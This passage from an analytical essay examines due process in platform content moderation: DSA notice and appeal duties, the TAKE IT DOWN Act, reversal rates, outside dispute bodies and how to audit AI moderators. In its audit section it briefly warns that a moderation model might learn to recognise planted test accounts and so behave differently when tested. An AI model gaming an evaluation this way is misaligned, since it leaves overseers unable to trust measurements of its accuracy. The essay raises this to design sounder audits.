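The test weighs one person's interests against the government's, so it leaves out the claimant when two private parties are in dispute. Waiting three days for a reply hardly affects the platform but may do the claimant serious harm, so that harm has to count too. It doesn't automatically justify acting on one side's word, though. Powell cited an earlier case about one private party seizing goods from another, in which the Court had required more than a one-sided application to a court clerk. A web form that removes a video on submission gives the respondent even less protection than such an application.

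The US constitutional right to due process limits governments, not private companies like Meta, so the English teachers who lost their accounts in March couldn't have used the *Mathews* test to demand a hearing. People can still use the test to judge a private platform's procedures.

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the US legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that government agencies weakened both notice and hearings by automating decisions about matters such as benefits. An agency can't explain a decision if its system keeps no record of the rules and facts behind it. A hearing does little good if the official in charge assumes the computer is right. Citron proposed that systems keep audit trails and that officials explain in detail why they relied on a computer's answer.

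An audit trail for a language model should include the version of the rule, every document and instruction the model received, and its answer. The model's written explanation alone isn't enough, because a model can give poor reasons for a reasonable verdict, as GPT-4o-mini did in the Indian car insurance case.

### What platforms have to tell people in the EU

Articles 16 and 17 of the DSA turn some of these ideas into duties for private companies. Under Article 16, anyone can notify a hosting service of content they consider illegal. The notice should explain why the content is illegal and say exactly where it appears. It should also include the sender's name and email address, unless the content concerns child sexual abuse. The sender also has to state that they believe in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete. The service must tell the sender what it decided and whether it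 used automation.

According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), Article 17 requires the platform to tell the respondent what the restriction is, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the rule it applied and why the content breaks that rule. The platform must also explain how to challenge the decision. But it doesn't have to ask for the respondent's side first, so the respondent may not hear about the dispute until the video is down.

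The reasons must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances". Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, point out that the law gives no benchmark, so each platform decides how specific to be. Their review of earlier research suggests that most set a low standard. One group of researchers estimated that more than 99.8% of the statements in the EU's public database cite the platform's own terms instead of a law. Another found that nearly half of the platforms it analysed gave no meaningful information beyond the compulsory category.

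The form may be part of the problem. It offers 17 categories, including a catch-all for other breaches of the platform's terms. The catch-all has subcategories for nudity and prohibited goods, which overlap with more specific categories. Any breach of a specific rule is also a breach of the terms, so a platform that picks the catch-all is answering truthfully. Ranucci and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to match platforms' rules to the categories, but its matches often differed from their human annotator's, and they consider the overlap in the form better evidence.

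The public database leaves out the content and personal data, so a respondent may have received a fuller explanation than researchers can see. Still, the notices people have published aren't encouraging. Instagram told Angie Nixon only that her page broke its standards on "account integrity", which gave her no specific allegation to answer.

A useful notice to the bakery's account holder might read: "Someone who sent us a company registration from 2019 says that this account copies their bakery. Your lease gives an address that we can't find on any map. Please send us another document with the address, or the landlord's contact details, by Friday." This tells an honest holder what is in doubt and how to respond. A model could write a notice this specific in seconds for each dispute, so the number of cases is no longer much of an excuse for vague ones.

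### Whether to name the claimant

A respondent who knows who complained can often give a better answer. An account holder might reply, "That's my former partner, who signed the business over to me in March, and here is the contract." Without the name, the holder may not realise which contract matters. Names also help people expose fraud. A reporter was able to write to the claimant in Monitori's case, which is how she learned that a hired agent had closed its channel.

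A woman who reports a violent former partner may be in danger if the platform gives him her name. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. She told the Board that the account holder had a history of violence and had stalked her. The Board found that her evidence made the threats more credible, but withheld some of it for her safety. Meta had referred the case, and the Board received no statement from the account holder.

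He therefore had no chance to answer that evidence. This matters less because anybody could see the bullseyes. If the ban had rested mainly on the secret details, a false claimant could have invented them, and nobody who could contradict them would have known about them.

A platform has several options between telling the respondent everything and telling them nothing.

| What the respondent learns | Where it works best | Main weakness |
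|---|---|---|
| Name, allegation and evidence | Ownership disputes between businesses | Exposes frightened claimants |
| Allegation and evidence, without the name | Threats and abuse visible in the post | The evidence may reveal who complained |
| Allegation and a summary of the evidence | Private messages or medical records | The respondent can't spot a forged detail |
| Allegation only | Immediate danger, for a short time | The respondent can do little except deny it |

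For most personal abuse, the second option seems best. The respondent can explain a threatening message without knowing whether its target, a friend or a stranger reported it. This doesn't work if only one other person could have known about the message, because disclosing it would reveal who complained. In that case, the platform should warn the claimant before it discloses anything and let her decide whether to continue.

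Ownership complaints are different because the claimant's identity is part of the claim. A person accused of posting someone else's song can't answer without knowing who claims to own it. Article 17 of the DSA takes roughly this approach, by having platforms reveal who sent a notice only where strictly necessary.

Liars also like anonymity, and someone who sells bans will use whichever complaint form offers it. So the platform should check the claimant's identity itself, even when it keeps the name secret. It can also ask the respondent to list a few people who might lie about them and why, then see whether the claimant is on the list. A match is a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the claimant's word, but it isn't evidence that the complaint is false, because a harasser would name his victim too.

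### How much detail to give

Detailed reasons help honest people correct mistakes, but they also help liars become more convincing. If a platform tells a forger that the lease uses a typeface designed two years after its date, the forger will use an older typeface in the next one.

The platform can disclose what it believes without disclosing every method it used to find out. The account holder needs to know that the platform doubts the lease's date, and may need to know about the typeface to explain it, but doesn't need to know which software flagged it or what score would have passed. Mass spammers deserve less detail, because they can test thousands of accounts against each explanation. The DSA exempts platforms from giving reasons when they remove deceptive high-volume commercial content.

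It is also better to ask the account holder for details before revealing what the records show. Suppose Instagram's records show that somebody opened the bakery account in Leeds in June 2019. If Instagram reveals this before asking the holder when and where they opened the account, a liar can give a matching answer.

A correct answer is weak evidence once impostors can prepare for the question, just as a document is weak evidence if it is easy to forge. The platform should therefore vary its questions and draw them from records that outsiders can't see.

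Once the holder has answered, the platform should reveal the conflicting record and wait for an explanation before it decides. Some honest holders will have forgotten a date, bought the phone second-hand or asked a cousin to set up the account. Even Eldridge, who lost, had received a summary of the evidence and had the right to look at the reports in his file. The platform can reasonably hold evidence back for one question as a test, but if it waits until after the verdict to reveal it, an honest person loses the chance to explain.

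### The harm of being wrong for a week

During the dispute, the platform must decide what to do with the account or post. In the bakery case, it could leave the account alone, take it down, hide it from search and recommendations, label it, or hold customers' deposits until the dispute ends. The right choice depends on how much harm each option would do in a week if the platform turned out to be wrong.

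Suppose an impostor would collect $2,000 in deposits in a week, while a genuine baker would lose $1,500 if the account disappeared. The other figures are also invented.

| Measure for one week | Harm if the holder is an impostor | Harm if the holder is genuine | Average harm at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the account alone | $2,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Take it down | $0 | $1,500 | $750 |
| Hide it from search and recommendations | $1,200 | $500 | $850 |
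| Label it "Ownership under review" | $800 | $700 | $750 |
| Hold the deposits | $100 | $300 | $200 |

Holding the deposits is far better than the alternatives at even odds, and it remains the best choice if the chance that the account holder is an impostor is between about 14% and 92%. So the platform can choose a sensible measure for the first week without knowing much about who owns the bakery, as long as that measure prevents the damage.

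Music claims can work the same way, since the video stays up while YouTube holds the revenue. There is no similar compromise for an intimate picture, because hiding it from recommendations leaves it open to anyone who has the link, and a label may attract attention. If the complaint is plausible, the picture should come down immediately. But a news article about next Sunday's election should normally stay up unless the evidence against it is strong, because removing it for a week destroys most of its value.

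Limiting reach and adding labels have their own problems, though they look milder than removal. A respondent may never notice that a platform has limited a post's reach, and so may never object. A label that repeats the accusation can ruin a business even if the accusation is false, so labels should state only what the platform knows, such as that two people claim the account.

A false claimant may also want only the interim measure. The man who contacted The Dog Book needed its pages offline for only 30 hours to collect his fee. If a platform takes pages down for a week whenever someone complains, the final verdict hardly matters to him. Delayed restoration under the DMCA has the same weakness.

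The harms in the table also grow each week, and Powell treated how long a wrongful loss might last as an important factor, so interim measures should have an end date. If the adjudicator hasn't decided by then, somebody should have to justify an extension, unless lifting the measure would endanger someone. The platform also shouldn't add a strike before the verdict, because an undecided complaint could then count towards closing an account.

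### Intimate pictures and the 48-hour rule

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) settles interim measures in the claimant's favour. Within 48 hours of receiving a valid request, a platform must remove an intimate picture published without consent and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The rule covers real pictures and realistic AI fakes. The request needs a signature, the picture's location, contact details and a brief statement of good-faith belief that the person shown didn't consent. The request doesn't have to be made under penalty of perjury.

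The Act has no counter-notice procedure. It protects a platform that removes a picture in good faith if the circumstances make unlawful publication apparent, even if the picture later turns out to be lawful. It does not similarly protect a platform that refuses a removal request in good faith.

Victims' advocates have good reason to want speed. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers uploaded 50 AI-generated nude images to X. They reported 25 as copyright infringements, and X removed all of them within 25 hours. They reported the other 25 under X's own policy on non-consensual nudity, and X removed none in three weeks. The lead researcher, Qiwei Li, concluded that X responds to legal pressure rather than to its stated policies.

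This is a small test of one platform, but a difference of 25 to 0 is very unlikely to be chance. The result also supports the critics, because the researchers posed as the people in the pictures, who didn't exist. X removed 25 images at the request of 25 fictional people, which suggests that it would also grant a liar's copyright request if the story was plausible.

EFF argues that the Act has no safeguards against bad-faith requests, and that small services won't have time to investigate within 48 hours. It expects people to use the Act against satire, journalism and political speech. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* makes a similar case and adds that sex workers and LGBTQ+ people are at particular risk. It also acknowledges the benefit to victims, who often fear that anyone who looks them up will find the pictures.

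The penalties give platforms an incentive to remove pictures, because a violation can cost $53,088. Suppose a platform thinks a request has only a 5% chance of being justified, and expects a penalty for one in 20 of the justified requests it refuses. Refusing the request would then cost it about $133 on average, while removing the picture may cost it a few cents in lost advertising.

The Act leaves unclear how much checking it requires. ZwillGen's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026), an analysis by a US law firm, sets out two readings, in which a request is valid either as soon as the form is complete or only if the picture falls under the law. The second reading fits better with the Act's protection for platforms, which depends on the circumstances of publication. But the Act doesn't specify what a platform should do when the uploader says that the person in the picture agreed.

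The Act does help with one kind of false denial. Its definition of consent excludes permission obtained by fraud or misrepresentation, and agreeing to be filmed doesn't by itself establish agreement to publication. So the contracts GirlsDoPorn obtained by promising not to put the videos online would be poor evidence of consent.

Enforcement has not yet settled the harder questions. The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the removal rule on May 19, 2026 and opened a website for complaints about platforms. RAINN, which supports survivors of sexual violence, welcomed the site in *One Year After the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) as a formal way to report platforms that ignore victims. The FTC had already written to 15 major companies, and it then warned 12 sellers of "nudify" tools that they appeared to have no removal process.

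Prosecutors have been more aggressive. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, by the US campaign group NCOSE, reports the first seizures of website domains and the first conviction, of a man who pleaded guilty in April. Those cases fall under the Act's criminal provisions and provide no guidance for a platform that has both a plausible removal request and a signed release.

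The FTC's guide for businesses recommends that platforms give each request a number and tell the person who made it whether the picture came down and, if not, why. The guide doesn't mention telling the uploader, but the Act doesn't prevent a platform from doing so or from restoring a picture.

A platform could therefore use the 48 hours to check whether the picture is intimate and whether the requester is the person shown. A model can do the first check within seconds, which would stop requests against news articles. The platform can do the second privately. If both checks support the request, the platform should remove the picture, tell the uploader why without adding any personal details, and invite a reply. It should restore the picture only on strong evidence, such as proof from an adult performer that the picture shows her and that a stranger filed the request in her name. This leaves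 some lawful pictures down for a few days, which seems less harmful than leaving a stolen one up.

### A choice of replies

YouTube has taken a more structured approach to claims that a video uses AI to imitate somebody's face or voice. These claims can block a video completely but don't lead to a strike. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, reports that in August YouTube announced four grounds on which an uploader can dispute one:

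- The person gave explicit, documented consent.
- The video is parody, satire or in the public interest.
- AI neither made nor altered the content.
- The person doesn't appear in it.

Liars can pick a defence from the menu, but they don't get the evidence for it there. For the first defence, YouTube can ask for the signed release and contact the person who supposedly signed it. The second requires a judgement about the video's purpose that no document can settle. The third calls for an original recording, and YouTube can settle the fourth by watching the video. Once the uploader has chosen a defence, the adjudicator can ask for one relevant thing instead of reading a long protest.

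YouTube will also show who filed the claim and whose likeness its system detected. The uploader presumably already knows whom the video imitates, but the filer's name can help, since an agent may have filed without authority. Rijo notes that YouTube hasn't said whether a person will carry out the review or how long it will take. A good set of questions won't help much if the review takes so long that people lose interest in the blocked video.

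### Banning an account

In the case of the threatened journalist, the Oversight Board agreed with Meta's decision to ban the account permanently. But it found that Meta had treated both sides badly. Meta hadn't reviewed the bullseye posts quickly, and it acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, an option most people don't have.

The Board thought the delay was also unfair to the account holder, who had posted death threats, because earlier action might have given him more chances to understand the rules and change his behaviour. In the year before the ban, Meta had restricted his account ten times, seven of them for 30 days. But the restrictions only stopped him from broadcasting live, which had nothing to do with the pictures he was posting. Meta told the Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules.

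There is no penalty between losing live video and losing the whole account, which matters when the evidence is uncertain. An adjudicator who is 85% sure that a serious accusation is true may think a ban too harsh and a warning too weak. The Oversight Board suggested making an account read-only for a set period, which would stop further abuse and leave the owner's photographs and contacts intact.

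It also found that Meta's published rules contradict each other. One page says users may lose the ability to create content for 30 days after five strikes, and another says after ten strikes. A respondent can't check whether a penalty is correct when the platform gives two versions of the rule.

The Board received more than 750 eligible comments. Many came from people who said they had lost accounts without understanding why, or that Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material when they had posted nothing like it. Some had received a rejection within moments of appealing, and several said they couldn't download their own content. The comments show what an innocent person would need, but not how often Meta makes mistakes, because people who feel wronged are the most likely to write in and some of them were surely guilty.

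Since this was a pilot case, the Board issued principles instead of formal recommendations. Banned users should still be able to see the reasons, learn what part automation played and send a written reply. The Board added that an appeal isn't effective if it puts the same decision through the same automated process. A model that receives the same file has no new information to change its decision, so the file has to include the respondent's explanation. In borderline cases, the Board wants platforms to prioritize human review.

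### What users consider fair

Explanations seem to make people more willing to accept a removal. In *"Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?"* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after each had a post removed. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% didn't understand the reason for it. People who had received an explanation or read the community's rules were more likely to consider the removal fair. The survey can't prove that the explanation caused this, since moderators may explain the clearest cases more often.

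Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, ran an online experiment with several forms of appeal against an automated decision. People offered any of these appeals rated the decision no fairer than people who had no appeal. They used their appeals to object to the decision, to automation and to moderation in general. Appealing may not have made the decision seem fairer because a written appeal doesn't feel like a hearing unless somebody visibly responds to it.

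In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed Facebook users moderation decisions and varied whether each was attributed to contractors, an algorithm, experts or a jury of users. The users considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries, but whether they agreed with a decision affected their judgment of legitimacy more than who had supposedly made it.

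Asking the parties whether a procedure was fair is an unreliable way to judge it. A liar who loses will call a correct decision unfair, and a fluent explanation from a chatbot may persuade an innocent person to accept a wrong decision. A more useful survey would ask the parties factual questions, such as what the accusation was and which evidence decided the case. If an honest respondent can't answer those, the notice has failed.

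## Appeals, outside review and audits of accuracy

An honest respondent can understand the accusation, answer it well and still lose. The next step is usually an appeal, but appeals correct mistakes only if people file them and the second reviewer can see what the first one missed. Platforms publish how many decisions they reverse, but finding out how many are wrong requires an audit.

### When a second look helps

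Appeals can achieve very little if the reviewer shares the first adjudicator's blind spots. Suppose a platform's first decisions are wrong 10% of the time, and every wrong decision leads to an appeal. If the reviewer misses 10% of the errors, 1% of all decisions stay wrong. If the reviewer has the same blind spots and misses 80% of the errors, 8% stay wrong.

What matters is whether the two adjudicators make their mistakes on different cases. If each is wrong with probability *e*, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that the second repeats an error by the first is

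*m* = *e* + ρ × (1 − *e*).

With no correlation, *m* is 10%. At a correlation of 0.56, the average that Hossain and colleagues found among leading models, *m* is about 60%, so 6% of all decisions would stay wrong. New evidence helps more than a new model. A model that decided wrongly without the bakery's lease may decide correctly once the account holder sends it.

Many people never appeal, though. If they appeal a share *a* of the wrong decisions, the share of all decisions that stay wrong is

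*e* × (1 − *a* × (1 − *m*)).

| Share of wrong decisions appealed | Still wrong if the reviewer misses 10% of errors | Still wrong if the reviewer misses 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 8% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 9% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 9.8% |

In the last row, even an excellent reviewer hardly changes the result. That row may be the most realistic for copyright, since uploaders challenge only about one in 200 Content ID claims.

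### When software closes the appeal

In September 2026, Meta shut down the Instagram account and 20-year-old Facebook account of Jasmine Ault, who works in marketing in Toronto. Minutes after she appealed, Ault learned that her case was closed and that she couldn't appeal again, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on reports by The Canadian Press and CBC News. Meta told her only that the account "doesn't follow our rules". She then paid $14.99 for a Meta Verified subscription, believing that it would let her reach a human, but she reached another chatbot, which closed her ticket.

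Nobody outside Meta knows why it disabled the accounts, so the ban may have been correct. Ault suspects a hacker because she found a record of suspicious login attempts shortly before the ban. Meta could check this in its own logs, but an appeal that ends within minutes leaves little time to ask her about it.

SmarterArticles describes an Australian case from 2025 in which Meta permanently disabled the business account of Madison Archer, a beautician, after she posted a video of herself and her daughter. She appealed minutes later and was unsuccessful, but Meta restored the account and apologised after ABC News got in touch. In another case, hackers seized Athenia Rodney's accounts. She sent identity documents, complained to the FTC and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but Constantin reports that nothing worked until the *New York Times* intervened. Journalists know no more than Meta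 about who used an account, so their enquiries probably worked by getting somebody to look at the file.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that people make the final decision on appeals of disabled accounts. But SC Media's *Meta says Meta AI outperforms humans in content moderation and security tasks* reports that Meta's AI support system also processes appeals. Both could be true if the software collects the appeals and a person quickly approves its recommendations, or if a person sees only the appeals that the software passes on. Meta could clear this up by publishing how many ban appeals people opened, how long they spent on each and how many bans they reversed.

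Repeated errors are the hardest kind for appeals to correct. A bug in Discord's safety systems may have caused about 8,200 wrongful bans between May and early July 2026 (Washenko, 2026, *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*). If a platform sends appeals back through software with such a bug, everyone affected loses again, and each user sees only their own case, not the pattern.

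### What Articles 20 and 21 require

Article 20 of the EU's DSA bans fully automated decisions on internal appeals, which is meant to make the second review more independent. On the looser reading mentioned earlier, though, staff could supervise the system without opening individual files, and the review would then be no more independent than one model checking another.

It isn't clear how strictly the European Commission enforces this rule. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) contains a question to the Commission about this. According to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026), the Commission has issued preliminary findings about platforms' reporting and appeal systems, and platforms that fall short risk fines of up to 6% of global revenue.

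Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets either side take the dispute to a certified outside body. These bodies must be impartial and independent, and must charge users no more than a nominal fee (Hughes, 2026, *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*). Hughes runs one of them, Appeals Centre Europe. The platform has to engage with the body in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow the decision. Users can still go to court.

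The European Commission lets users choose any certified body that handles their type of dispute. That prevents a platform from picking a reviewer that favors it, but a body that rarely sided with users might attract few cases. Regulators could check whether bodies favor users by sending the same test disputes to several of them and comparing the decisions.

### What outside bodies decided

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It made 10,285 decisions and took 65 days on average. In 7,378 cases (72%), the platform hadn't sent the content, so the Centre decided for the user by default. It reviewed the content in the other 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them.

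A default decision doesn't show that the platform was wrong. Some platforms said they couldn't find the content, although users had provided the details the platforms had agreed to accept. Black Belt News Network reported that YouTube sent nothing at first and said the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards YouTube needed to share user data. YouTube and the Centre have since signed an agreement, and YouTube has begun to send content.

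User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, is the other large source of figures. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that it received 8,749 cases in 2025 and declared 4,281 inadmissible. Eder and Russo work for User Rights. Among cases about restricted content that User Rights expected the platform to supply, it decided 66% on the basis of missing information, nearly always in the user's favor.

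These defaults explain much of the disagreement between published success rates:

| Decisions counted | Share against the platform |
|---|---|
| Appeals Centre Europe, after reviewing the content | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, including defaults | 88% |
| User Rights, cases with a substantive legal review | 72.1% |
| User Rights, all concluded proceedings | 84.4% |
| Outside bodies' closed cases on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, first half of 2025 | 52% |
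| Very large platforms' own reports, second half of 2025 | 85.5% |

The 52% comes from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard calculated the 85.5% from platforms' reports, and it probably includes many defaults.

Even 59% isn't the platforms' error rate, because users chose which decisions to contest. Advocacy groups sent more than 1,000 of the cases that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed, all of them about content that platforms had left up. The centre decided 68% of those against the platform, but a group that campaigns against hate speech will naturally send clear examples.

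People who had lost an account were the least likely to have their cases reviewed. They sent Appeals Centre Europe more than 5,000 eligible disputes, but it could review the content in fewer than 150, and it overturned about a third of those bans. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 disputes about its accounts. The Centre requests the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but that post might not show that a hacker wrote it.

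The Centre doesn't accept disputes about impersonation, hacked accounts or copyright, so the baker couldn't use it. It mostly compares posts with rules. Its figures are good evidence that platforms misapply their rules in many contested cases, but they give little information about how often platforms believe a liar.

Winning an appeal also doesn't guarantee a remedy. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on cases from three advocacy groups and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. At User Rights, another review body, what finally happened to the content matched its recommendation in nearly 90% of TikTok cases but only about 13% of Meta cases. Users got what they wanted in 69% of TikTok cases, 53% of LinkedIn cases and fewer than 7% of Meta cases.

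In the earlier example, if the platform made only 13% of the reviewer's corrections, 8.8% of decisions would stay wrong even if everyone appealed and the reviewer caught 90% of the errors. A less accurate outside reviewer would therefore be more useful if the platform followed its decisions.

### What a reversal rate measures

Outside disputes are rare compared with internal appeals. The European Commission says platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in the DSA's first two years, or 30% of those appealed. According to Maynard, very large platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million internal appeals from the second half of 2025 for which they published the result. Google Search received another 17.8 million appeals and didn't disclose how many decisions it reversed.

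| Service | Appeals decided, second half of 2025 | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 514,510 | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2,259,329 | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 427,067 | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15,411,338 | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 130,767 | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7,012,932 | 9.6% |

A 90% success rate for appeals suggests problems with Google Shopping's first decisions, unless merchants usually fix their listings before they appeal. A 10% rate is harder to interpret, because YouTube may make better first decisions than TikTok, receive weaker appeals or review them less carefully.

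Suppose two platforms each make 10,000 decisions, of which 1,000 are wrong. On each, people appeal 500 of the wrong decisions and 900 of the right ones. The first platform's reviewer corrects 450 errors but also reverses 90 right decisions, for a reversal rate of 39%. The second platform's reviewer, who tends to miss the same errors as the first adjudicator, corrects 100 errors and reverses 18 right decisions, for a rate of 8%. The second platform has a much lower reversal rate, but it leaves 918 decisions wrong, compared with 640 on the first.

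Platforms also publish accuracy figures that seem to conflict with the number of decisions they reverse. TikTok (2025) put its moderation accuracy at 99.2% for the first half of 2025, when it removed about 27.8 million pieces of content in the EU. If the other 0.8% were wrongful removals, they would total about 222,000. In the next six months, TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions on appeal. The appeals may include other restrictions and rejected reports, so the figures don't strictly contradict each other. But people who saw only the 99.2% figure would badly underestimate how often TikTok reverses its decisions.

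The error rate also depends on the denominator. Meta's wrongful removals come to less than 0.1% of everything people post. As a share of removals, they came to almost 10% on Facebook and 13% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*. That was more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. The share of removals is the more useful figure for someone whose post has just been removed.

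### Whether Meta's models make fewer errors

Meta says its new models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. According to heise online, these figures are averages from internal tests. Meta's statement doesn't include the number of cases or the reviewers' error rate, so it is hard to tell how large the improvement is.

Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, and 100 of those removals are wrong, which is close to Meta's figure for Facebook. If the models made 13% fewer mistakes and found 10% more violations, they would make 87 wrongful removals and 990 correct ones. About 8% of their removals would be wrong, down from 10%. At Meta's scale, that improvement would spare millions of people a wrongful removal, but appeals would still be necessary.

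The effect of the 10% increase depends even more on how many violations reviewers find. If reviewers find 90 of every 100 violations, the models find 99, but if reviewers find 50, the models find 55 and still miss 45.

An average can also hide groups for whom the models are worse than human reviewers. Suppose 80% of the human reviewers' mistakes concern posts in widely used languages and 20% concern posts in smaller ones. If the models make 20% fewer mistakes in the first group and 15% more in the second, the total still falls by 13%. Employees told the Guardian that Meta's systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta says the new models cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, but that figure doesn't measure how accurately they judge posts in each language.

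To score a model, Meta also needs ground truth, the answers it treats as correct. Meta says it compares the models' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. This is a sensible way to test whether a model understands a nudity rule, but it doesn't work for the bakery dispute, because an experienced reviewer who reads the same file doesn't know who founded the business either.

Suppose experts decide ownership disputes correctly 80% of the time. On Meta's test, a model that copied all their answers would score 100% despite being wrong in a fifth of cases, while a model that was always right would score 80%.

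Even for ordinary posts, measurements can depend on how people label the samples. Meta reported that the share of Instagram views involving adult nudity or sexual activity rose by about half in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. It attributed the apparent rise to better training and new workflows for the reviewers who do the labelling.

Meta also says AI cut user reports of high-profile impersonation by 80%. This is closer to the baker's problem, but reports could fall even if Meta wrongly banned many people who share a celebrity's name. The ground truth about a disputed identity has to come from stronger evidence than the case file, such as a confession, a court's findings after hearing both sides or a login record that the first adjudicator never checked.

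### A better audit

Aswad, Carozza and colleagues explain in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that the Oversight Board's co-chairs want Meta to regularly audit its models' actual performance and publish its test results. The co-chairs also want independent oversight. An audit of disputed complaints would need two kinds of case, because auditors could not answer every question with either kind alone.

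The first is a random sample of the platform's real decisions, including those that nobody appealed. Auditors should investigate each one more thoroughly than the platform did, by contacting both parties, asking for original files and checking logs. They shouldn't see the platform's verdict until they have reached their own. Some cases will remain undetermined, and the auditors should report how many instead of dropping them. If 5% of cases are undetermined and the error rate among the rest is 1%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%.

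The second is a set of planted disputes whose answers the auditors know because they wrote them. They could set up two test accounts and an invented small bakery, give one tester a genuine history with the account and the other a forged lease, and have both argue their cases. The set should include disputes with two honest parties, a lying claimant, a lying respondent and two liars. Among both the liars and the honest testers, some should write badly and some should use the best available chatbot, so that the auditors can separate the effect of lying from the effect of fluent writing.

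Planted cases show whether an adjudicator can be deceived by particular lies, but not how common those lies are. The cases must also look real. If every test account is three days old, the model or the platform's staff may learn to recognise the test. Auditors should run the accounts for months before using them and keep the list of accounts from the team that builds the model. They should never file a false complaint against a real user as a test.

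For each kind of case, the auditors should report how often the platform acts on untrue complaints and how often it refuses true ones. A single accuracy figure could hide the fact that an adjudicator believes every claimant. The auditors should also report both rates separately for each language and, where people volunteer the information, for groups that face more false reports.

The sample has to be large. To measure a proportion *p* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, auditors need about

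*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

cases. For an error rate of 1% and a margin of 0.2 percentage points, that is

3.84 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.002² ≈ 9,500.

Without an estimate of the error rate, auditors would need a total of about 190,000 cases to measure it to within one percentage point in each of 20 languages. If the rate is around 5%, about 1,800 cases per language are enough. Auditors could also accept a wider margin for smaller languages.

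Measuring accuracy separately for true and untrue complaints requires an even larger sample. In the earlier example, only 6% of complaints were untrue, so auditors would have to draw about 158,000 random complaints to find 9,500 untrue ones. Using planted cases takes much less work because the auditors decide how many of the complaints are false.

A large sample doesn't correct the auditors' own mistakes. If the platform is wrong in 1% of cases and the auditors misjudge 2% at random, they will find an error rate of about 3%. They would report a margin of error of a few tenths of a percentage point, even though their figure is three times the true rate. Two auditors should therefore judge some of the cases independently, and the planted disputes should also go to the auditors' own investigators.

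### Can appeals correct a whole system?

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that regulators rely too much on individual appeals. A platform makes millions of decisions through software, priorities and staffing that it chose beforehand. Regulators instead picture moderation as a court that applies rules to one post after another, so they try to improve it by giving each user more review. Douek wants them to examine the platform's earlier choices and how it checks its own system.

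Much of the evidence supports Douek. Appeals come from people who know the procedure and expect it to work, so they are a poor sample of everyone affected. Appeals also correct mistakes one at a time. If 2,000 of the 8,200 people banned by the Discord bug had appealed and all had won, the other 6,200 would have stayed banned until somebody found the bug.

Disputed complaints differ from most moderation because sometimes only the parties have the relevant evidence or know that it exists. An auditor who studies a million case files can find a badly chosen threshold, but won't find a bakery's lease that nobody asked for. An appeal is partly a way to get such evidence into the file.

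User Rights provides some support for this reply. It sends the complainant's explanation to the platform at the start of a case, and the platform may then change its decision. Eder and colleagues report that platforms did so in 35.8% of completed cases. The explanations may have contained new information, but platforms may also have changed their decisions because they expected to lose. The share of changed decisions ranged from about 2% at one platform to more than half at another, which suggests that a platform's willingness to reconsider matters a great deal.

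Platforms can use appeals to find faults that also affect other people. The platform should record the cause of each reversal, such as a forged date, a misread rule or a hacked account. When several reversals share a cause, it should search its past decisions for similar cases and reopen them, whether or not those people appealed. The random audit can then show how many it still missed. This would meet much of Douek's objection while still letting the respondent produce the lease.

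### Which cases should go to a person

A person can't read every dispute, and reading a file again adds little if the model already has all the facts. A reasonable rule is to send a case to a person if

- a wrong decision would be hard to undo, as with a permanent ban or the loss of somebody's main income;
- the verdict changes when the model reads the parties in the other order, when another model decides or when the assumptions vary within a plausible range; or
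- an important piece of evidence needs a check that the model can't make, such as a call to a landlord.

The platform should also send a small random share of the remaining cases to human reviewers, because a model can be consistently and confidently wrong. It shouldn't charge for access to a human reviewer, as Ault thought Meta was doing, because the people who can pay don't necessarily have the best cases.

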